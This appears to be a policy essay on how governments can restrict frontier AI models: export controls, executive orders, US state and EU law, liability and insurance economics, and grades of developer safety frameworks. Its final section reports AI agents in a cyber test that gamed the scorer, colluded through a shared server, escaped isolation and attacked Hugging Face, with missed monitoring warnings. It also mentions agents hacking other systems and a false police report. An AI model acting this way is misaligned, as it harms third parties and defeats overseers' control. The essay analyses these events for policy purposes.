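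The government could instead have used the public control list or sanctions law, but these have problems too. The Biden administration had created a control list entry for model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule containing it in May 2025. BIS could still write a new entry, and Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a temporary category so that every developer would know which capabilities concern the government. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred the use of sanctions law against "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

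### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. It mainly argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It had few other arguments available, because the Act exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review federal agencies. A plaintiff can hardly challenge how BIS weighed the evidence, but can still claim that BIS had no power to act.

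Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said that until there were clear rules, every company building on American AI faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As a lawyer for the plaintiff, she had an interest in presenting the case as important, but she is right that the withdrawal left the question open. BIS could send another such letter at any time, and the developer would have to obey it or risk prosecution while the courts decided whether it was lawful.

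The department withdrew the controls only a week after Legion sued, which also shows how hard it is to test a short restriction in court.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that seemed to rule out anything like it. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified assessment of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

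Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The public could wait considerably longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the release to trusted partners.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents agencies from using section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but it does not promise that the government will not block models. Section 5 leaves in place any authority agencies have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so Anthropic could not have used section 3(c) to defeat the letter.

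Lawyers saw early on that the framework might not stay voluntary in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, noted that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become expected standards. OpenAI soon came under more direct pressure over GPT-5.6 Sol.

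The White House announced in early August that the framework was finished, but refused to disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Representatives of more than ten companies discussed it with officials on 4 August. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the fullest public description of that meeting. Officials told the companies that the framework would not apply to open-weight models for the time being. This exception is strange from a safety point of view, because open-weight models most need a check before release, since nobody can recall them afterward.

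On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations, including the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some details might have to stay secret but argued that a process known only to the largest companies put smaller laboratories at a disadvantage. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

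The pressure on developers resembles licensing, but a real licensing law would differ in two ways. It would set out what a company had to prove to get a licence, and it would let the company appeal a refusal. A developer that delays a launch at the government's request has no such standard to meet and no refusal to appeal. If it declines the request, the June executive order gives officials no power to stop the launch, so they would have to use another law, as they did with Anthropic.

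### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team and an independent external auditor should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

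Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is not legally binding, although it mentions that laws or regulations might follow one day.

The original text had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

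Neither the accord nor the deadlines give anyone outside a company the power to stop a release. The company chooses its auditor. An auditor who finds that a safeguard does not work reports this to the board committee, and the company decides what to do. The accord could still help officials decide on a later restriction, because an auditor's report would give them better evidence than a rival company's phone call, if they saw it.

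### California and New York

The two main state laws require developers to publish safety information and report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowing employees.

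California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, which makes a voluntary document partly enforceable. But the developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The attorney general cannot fine a company for releasing a dangerous model if a permissive framework allowed the release, and the law gives no official the power to block a release. California still has to choose how to apply these duties, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those choices to influence AI policy well beyond the state.

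The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further, forbidding developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. As a result, New York will be able to punish developers for concealing a danger but not for releasing a dangerous model. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

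The federal government may also challenge laws of this kind in court. Trump told agencies in December 2025 to contest state regulation of AI.

### The European Union's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a power to restrict a general-purpose model because of its risks. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The developer of such a model does not need permission to release it, but must test it, reduce those risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

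The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself, with access to the model's inner workings if necessary. It can do this when a developer's documents do not show whether it has complied, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Article 93 then lets the Commission request any of three things:

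1. that the developer take steps to comply with its duties;
2. that it reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk;
3. that it restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer makes there legally binding.

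Oddly, the Act sets a specific test for the second measure but not for the third, which is the most severe. Article 93 requires only that the measures be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could argue that it may recall a model merely because its developer has broken a duty, without proving that the model is dangerous. A developer would answer that EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a recall is lawful only if the model poses a serious danger that no milder measure would remove. The EU's courts would have to decide.

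The Commission could not use these enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments it proposed in November 2025, sought to delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, but not this date. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The powers are only four months old and the Commission must take several steps before ordering a recall, so it would be surprising if it had already ordered one.

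European regulators have, however, restricted AI services under older laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The authority acted to protect privacy and children, not because of what the model could help people do. An official can therefore restrict a model quickly without an AI law if the developer has probably broken another law.

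### Britain and China

Britain has no law that lets a minister block a frontier model because of what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only because developers agree to it. Levi and colleagues nevertheless consider the government's role in evaluation more established in Britain than in the American framework. The institute can tell a developer about a dangerous flaw it finds, but has no power of its own to require a delay.

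China comes closest to requiring a licence before release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to register the service before they launch it. Regulators can also suspend a service that breaks the rules.

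China's tests deal mainly with a model's answers. They cover dangers to the state and the political system, as well as discrimination, privacy and false information. Under government guidance, at least 90% of a sample of answers should be acceptable. A chatbot could pass while having a serious ability to attack computer networks. The measures also exempt models that a company uses internally or does not offer to the mainland public. China has a strong power to prevent a release, but designed it mostly to control harmful content.

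### What has to happen before officials can act

These powers depend on three different triggers.

| Trigger | Where it applies | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| A broken duty | California, New York from 2027, the EU, China | Fine the developer in the two states; restrict or withdraw the model in the EU; refuse registration or suspend the service in China |
| A finding of risk | The EU | Require the developer to reduce the risk, and probably restrict or recall the model |
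| A claim of national security | The United States | Require a licence at once, under a disputed reading of export law |

If a developer has followed its framework, filed every report and honestly judged its model safe enough, it has broken no duty, so the first trigger is of little use to a government that disagrees. The other two triggers have opposite weaknesses. The Commission has to build a case and hear the developer's answer, which could take months it might not have during a spreading cyberattack. The Commerce Department can act in an afternoon on evidence it never shows the developer.

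The American power also has a gap, because export law applies to foreigners and does not cover an American in Ohio who uses a jailbreak to attack a hospital. The gap was not apparent in June because Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality. A developer able to do so might comply with the same letter and leave the model running for all citizens and permanent residents in the United States.

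## Why might a risk that is acceptable to a developer be unacceptable to the public?

A developer can estimate a model's risk correctly, follow its own safety framework and still release a model that leaves the public worse off. This might happen for four reasons.

Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, even if neither they nor the hospital ever used the model. Economists call this an external harm, because the victims have no part in the deal between the company and its customers. So far these harms have been small. Several appear in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against five frontier developers on 12 November. OpenAI's agents tried to hack a university library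 in New Mexico and got into an Australian government health database, and an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report.

A company also cannot lose more than it owns. If it owes more than that, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the remaining losses. Its shareholders lose their shares but keep their other assets. OpenAI's framework counts hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe, and a developer might be unable to pay even that much, especially if its share price had collapsed after the disaster.

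A developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Anthropic told investors that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and later resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". That is one insider's opinion, but both companies' safety frameworks also take competition into account.

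Finally, the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). An investor can weigh that warning against the expected profit, but a farmer in Kenya who owns no shares and has never used a chatbot faces the same catastrophe and has no say in the decision.

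### A worked example

Suppose releasing a model would earn the developer $2 billion and give users another $2 billion in value beyond what they pay. The model has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm to outsiders, and the developer could pay at most $500 billion of that. Everyone agrees on these figures.

The expected harm is 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion. But the developer expects to pay only 0.1% of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, so it expects to gain $1.5 billion from the release. Society, meaning the developer, the users and the outsiders together, expects to lose $1 billion.

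In general, let *D* be the developer's gain, *U* the users' gain, *p* the probability of disaster, *H* the harm and *A* the most the developer can pay. When *H* is larger than *A*:

- the developer gains from a release if *D* > *p* × *A*;
- society gains from a release if *D* + *U* > *p* × *H*.

On the figures above, the developer would release the model at any probability below 0.4%, while society would want to stop the release at any probability above 0.08%. If the probability is between those two numbers, more accurate testing would not bring them to the same decision.

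The example does not always favour restriction, however. The table changes the users' gain and then the developer's.

| | Original case | Users gain more | Developer also earns less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain | $2bn | $2bn | $0.3bn |
| Users' gain | $2bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| Expected harm | $5bn | $5bn | $5bn |
| Developer's expected payment | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Developer's expected result | +$1.5bn | +$1.5bn | −$0.2bn |
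| Society's expected result | −$1bn | +$7bn | +$5.3bn |

In the second case, a government that blocked the release would cost society $7 billion. The developer's own result is the same as in the original case because it includes neither the users' extra gain nor the harm the developer could never pay for. To show that a release is a bad idea, an official must therefore estimate what users would lose if it were blocked, as well as show that the developer would not pay for most of the harm.

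In the third case, the developer withholds a model that society would want, because it would face $0.5 billion in expected payments while users got nearly all the benefit. The power to block models would not help here, so a government would have to pay the developer to release the model or limit the developer's liability, as the US Congress did for nuclear power operators in 1957.

Competition makes the developer's incentives worse. If another month of testing would halve the chance of disaster in the original case, it would save society $2.5 billion in expected harm but the developer only $0.25 billion in expected payments. If the developer would also lose $0.5 billion in profit to a rival during that month, it will skip the testing. Society loses little from that transfer, since one company gains what the other loses. The delay would therefore still benefit society unless waiting a month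 cost users about $2.5 billion. The reduction in expected harm would also be smaller if customers moved to a rival whose model was just as dangerous, unless the rival had to wait too.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers could release too many dangerous models even if they all cared only about the public good. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each member of a group can take an action alone, and each has to judge from imperfect evidence whether the action would do good. If it would do harm, most members may see this and hold back, but the action still happens if one member misjudges it and goes ahead, so the most optimistic member effectively decides for the whole group.

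Suppose that six developers have each built a model that is too dangerous to release, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe enough to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all six judge correctly is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The public therefore faces a 47% chance that at least one dangerous model is released.

In practice, developers' mistakes are correlated, because developers publish similar safety frameworks, run some of the same public tests and hire some of the same outside evaluators. If all six relied on the same test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a dangerous release would fall to 10%. The real chance is probably between that and the figure for independent mistakes. For example, a test they all share might miss the danger 5% of the time, with separate errors making up the rest of each developer's 10%. The chance that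 at least one developer releases the model would then be 31%.

Shared methods also have a drawback. If the six developers make independent mistakes, the chance that they all approve a dangerous model is one in a million, so at least one will almost certainly refuse to release it, and that refusal could alert officials. If they all use the same test, there is a 10% chance that all six approve the model and no refusal alerts officials. Shared tests are safer if the first release would do irreversible damage, but independent tests might be better if officials could still withdraw the first model in time.

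Developers also react to each other's decisions. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that someone in this position give weight to the others' judgement, so a developer whose five rivals are holding back should wonder what they have noticed. But once one developer goes ahead, commercial pressure pushes the rest to follow, so one company's mistake could make another's more likely. OpenAI's framework makes some allowance for this pressure.

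Government review adds a second check that a dangerous model has to pass. If one authority reviewed all six models and missed the danger one time in five, the chance of a dangerous release would fall from 47% to about 9%. This assumes that the authority's mistakes are unrelated to the developers', which will not be true if it mostly reads their test reports. The curse can also work in reverse. If six governments could each block a model worldwide, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe one, a safe model would be blocked 47% of the time.

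### Could developers pay for the harm instead?

The main alternative to restriction is liability, which lets developers decide but makes them compensate anyone they harm. The standard comparison of the two is the economist Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), a working paper that became a journal article in 1984. He argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

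One argument for liability is that it leaves the decision with the developer, who usually understands its model better than an official does. Even Amodei, who calls for binding regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, accepts there that regulators often lack the information to make the right decision.

Developers' limited ability to pay for harm favours regulation, for the reason the worked example gives. So does the chance that they will escape a lawsuit. Someone whose bank account is emptied in a cyberattack may never learn which model or models the attacker used. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be no record of its use.

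Cost is harder to judge. Courts act only after someone has been harmed, whereas a regulator has to examine every release, including the safe ones. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argued that regulation would be cheap because only a few companies could train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. There are still few such companies, but OpenAI alone released two frontier models between July and September 2026, so a regulator would be busier than Belfield expected.

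Shavell concluded that liability is appropriate for the typical accident and direct regulation for major hazards to health or the environment. Frontier developers create both kinds of risk. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight US states and several private plaintiffs sued OpenAI in October. The states allege that ChatGPT hurt children and gave adults dangerous medical advice. The victims in such cases can identify the product, and the company can probably afford to compensate them. Neither is likely to be true after an engineered pandemic.

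A government can use both liability and regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that combining them is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators have imperfect information and injurers may escape paying for the harm they cause. For frontier models, a regulator could forbid releases that might cause more harm than the developer could ever pay for, and leave smaller harms to the courts.

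### Insurance and taxes

Liability would work better if the developer paid before the disaster, while it still had money, and insurance is one way to arrange this. A policy covering the full $5 trillion in the example would cost at least $5 billion, the expected harm, so a developer expecting to earn $2 billion would not release the model. The insurer would estimate the risk, and would lose money if its estimate was too low.

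No insurer sells such a policy. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, and that its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Accounts of the filing differ. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that there may be no single insurer with the capacity, while the advocacy groups, paraphrasing a later version, write that the entire industry may not have it. The difference matters because insurers can share a risk that is too large for any one of them only if the industry as a whole has the capacity.

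A law could require developers to buy as much liability insurance as insurers will sell. Shavell has analysed both requiring insurance and forbidding it for companies that could not pay for the harm they might cause. One reason to forbid it is that an insured company has less reason to be careful if the insurer cannot see what it is doing. An insurer of frontier models would need to inspect safeguards and charge more when they were weak, which would take much the same skills as a government tester needs.

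Governments could also charge a tax equal to the expected harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) compares liability with such taxes and with regulation. A tax would not require an insurer with $5 trillion, but officials would have to estimate the probability of disaster, the same estimate they would need to justify a restriction. A $5 billion tax would also stop the release in the table's second case, even though society would gain from it, unless the developer could collect more of the users' $10 billion.

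### California's suit against OpenAI

California is now testing how far existing law can hold a frontier developer responsible. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. Its two legal claims are that OpenAI engaged in unfair business practices and that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the whole community shares.

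Harm to outsiders is central to California's case against OpenAI. The California Department of Justice says in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that outsiders "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His answer suggests that a court order against OpenAI alone would leave much of the danger in place, but even if he is correct, that does not show that OpenAI took enough care.

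Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus any money OpenAI obtained improperly and any profits it made from the alleged practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If the court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million users, and counted each user as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $5 billion.

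The court orders may matter more than the penalties. Liability in Shavell's sense makes a company pay for harm it has done, and the harm at Hugging Face was modest because the agents got into only five customer datasets. Compensation on that scale would hardly deter anyone, though the same failure with a different target might have been disastrous. Bonta is asking the judge to make OpenAI change its practices because of the danger they pose. A judge who agreed would have to decide which safeguards are adequate, as a regulator would, but without a regulator's staff. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the advocacy groups want their court to go further and halt the development of new models at all five companies.

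Two of Shavell's concerns already apply to the California case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, and victims cannot sue over an intrusion they have never heard of. OpenAI also allegedly withheld detailed information from his investigators. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), Bonta complains that the company answered subpoenas with public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. But the suit came four months after the attack, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

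### Reputation and voluntary restraint

A developer has reasons besides legal liability to be careful. Customers may leave after an accident, and Anthropic even lists damage to Amodei's personal reputation among its business risks. These pressures should make companies more careful about ordinary failures. However, customers can react only to accidents they know about. And because a company's reputation is part of its value, losing it adds nothing to the company's losses in a disaster that destroys the company.

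Developers do sometimes hold back voluntarily. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic delayed training its next model in late November (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). These decisions presumably disadvantaged both companies, which suggests that developers don't always choose speed. But each company decided when its own pause would end. Anthropic asked for mandatory checks when it announced its delay, which makes sense if it expects its rivals to carry on.

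### Who should set the acceptable level of risk?

Even if the developer has estimated the risk correctly and could pay for all the harm, somebody still has to decide whether a 0.1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster is acceptable. Building the model gives the developer no special insight into how much danger other people should have to live with.

The sums in the example already include a judgement of this kind, that one disaster costing $5 trillion is no worse than five thousand separate losses of $1 billion. A country could recover from the smaller losses one at a time but perhaps not from the single disaster, so its citizens might reasonably refuse the release even if it brought users $10 billion. Or they might accept more danger than the developer would, if they thought the model would help cure cancer.

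Risks also add up across developers. If developers together made 20 releases a year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be 18%, even though each developer could truthfully describe its own release as a one-in-a-thousand risk. Only a body with authority over all developers could limit the total risk.

Belfield points out that regulators already have to approve other dangerous activities in advance, such as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block a release if independent testing shows an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. His support carries some weight because his own company would have to comply, although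 an established developer can afford to comply more easily than a new one.

Companies routinely impose risks on strangers without asking them. Any lorry might kill a pedestrian, for example, but legislators set speed limits and vehicle standards, and pedestrians can vote for stricter ones. Nobody in the United States has set a comparable limit for frontier models.

It is harder to say which public should decide. A pandemic would spread beyond the United States, but American officials answer only to American voters. Holding public office does not give them the consent of everyone their decisions affect. When the June 2026 order cut off British hospitals' access to Fable 5, their patients had no more say in that decision than in Anthropic's decision to release it.

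The argument from legitimacy therefore most strongly supports a limit that legislators set in advance and apply to every developer. It gives little support to the June order, since Lutnick's letter specified no acceptable level of risk. Such a limit can also protect developers, because if a company correctly judged its model to be within the limit, an official would need some other reason to block it.

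## How far can developers' own risk judgements be trusted?

Even if legislators set a limit on acceptable risk, someone has to estimate whether a particular model falls within it, and at present that is mostly the developer. Estimates of catastrophic risk can't be checked by comparing them with events. A developer that put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand could look right for years even if the true chance were one in fifty. The available evidence is less direct and concerns how precise developers' promises are, whether developers have kept them, and what went wrong when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

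### Grades for the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) at SaferAI, a research organisation, graded twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing decisions about them. A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

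| | Overall | Identifying | Analysing | Reducing | Governing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practices combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

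The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve on every criterion. A typical developer could therefore triple its score just by copying the others.

Ten of the twelve companies did fairly well at setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but all twelve scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would accept. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of danger not already on their lists. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

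Anthropic's 34% measures its written policy against a deliberately demanding standard, not the share of risk it controls. Because Stelling and colleagues graded documents, a careful company with a short policy would score badly. They also checked whether a framework contained a process, not how good the process was, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. Graders who look at other evidence rank companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which is no longer in force.

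These scores show that an outsider would often struggle to prove that a developer had broken its word, because terms like "severe" and "acceptable" are vague enough to allow almost any decision. The scores are not evidence of bad faith or of mistakes about particular models.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether 16 AI companies had kept the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from them in 2023. The commitments included outside testing, protection of model weights and public reporting on safety. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had done what it promised.

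The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all scored at least 60%.

OpenAI's 83% from Wang and colleagues is compatible with its 33% from SaferAI. Wang and colleagues assessed whether OpenAI could show that it had kept its promises to the White House, while SaferAI compared the promises in OpenAI's framework with good practice in more mature industries. A company that keeps modest promises can score well on the first assessment and poorly on the second.

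Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. But a zero only means that the researchers found no public proof. Outside the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish any, and they have good reason to keep their defences secret from thieves. Some of the eleven hardly develop models at all. The zeros are weak evidence that companies broke their promises, and better evidence that the White House made a mistake in 2023 by collecting the commitments without arranging for anyone to check them. The 2026 accord at least calls for auditors.

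### Promises that developers rewrote

Several developers have loosened their frameworks since the start of 2025. All but one of the comparisons below come from Stelling and colleagues. The Anthropic change was described earlier.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A threshold for speeding up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example | A threshold relative to "historical rates", with no number |
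| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Its argument that a model is safe "will be updated" after further testing | The argument "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| xAI, 2025 | A promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A dedicated effort to find new categories of risk | No such effort in the framework |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A pause if protections were not ready, whatever rivals did | No commitment to pause alone |

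Some of these changes could be improvements. For example, Google DeepMind may have dropped the figure of a doubling in the speed of AI research because nobody can easily measure it. But neither Google DeepMind nor xAI gave reasons that would let outsiders tell whether it was fixing a mistake or weakening a commitment. Anthropic explained its change at length, which makes bad faith less likely, but the change still took away the 2023 promise to pause from anyone who had relied on it.

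Other clauses let developers relax their requirements without rewriting their policies. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a rival moved ahead without equivalent safeguards, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI's clause on rivals has stricter conditions, and it drew particular attention when the company added it in April 2025, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Meta's most serious threshold applies only to a model that "would uniquely enable" an attack, so Meta's model could fall below it if a rival had an equally dangerous one.

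Clauses like these can lower standards across the industry even if every company is honest. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can relax its own to match, and a third can then compare itself with both. The industry again argues that fixed thresholds would favour careless rivals. Since the companies published these clauses in advance, using one would not be deceitful, but the clauses make a developer's present safeguards a poor guide to those it will have next year.

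OpenAI has also tightened its rules. In August 2026 it introduced automated monitoring of its most capable models during training (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they have to pause the run. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, which suggests that it is not just for show. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was also rewriting its safety framework.

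### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI made these changes after the best-documented case of a frontier developer misjudging its own model. The trouble arose during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent (a model working on its own with software tools) had to attack a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test.

ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not allow an attack. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they discovered they could leave messages on an internal server that supplied them with software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700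 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They hoped to find clues there about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway to help the other agents.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a series of missed warnings:

- On 26 May, agents in training got onto the internet through a flaw in the server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.
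- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the server had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Agents found another flaw, and by 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's servers.
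- On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion three days earlier.

This looks like an honest error. OpenAI had nothing to gain from an attack on another company, and it concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the new monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because the company underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The error may also have been careless. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring".

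METR confirmed much of what the agents did, but not the list of warnings. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and METR agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. OpenAI's account of the warnings is fairly believable, since they reflect badly on the company.

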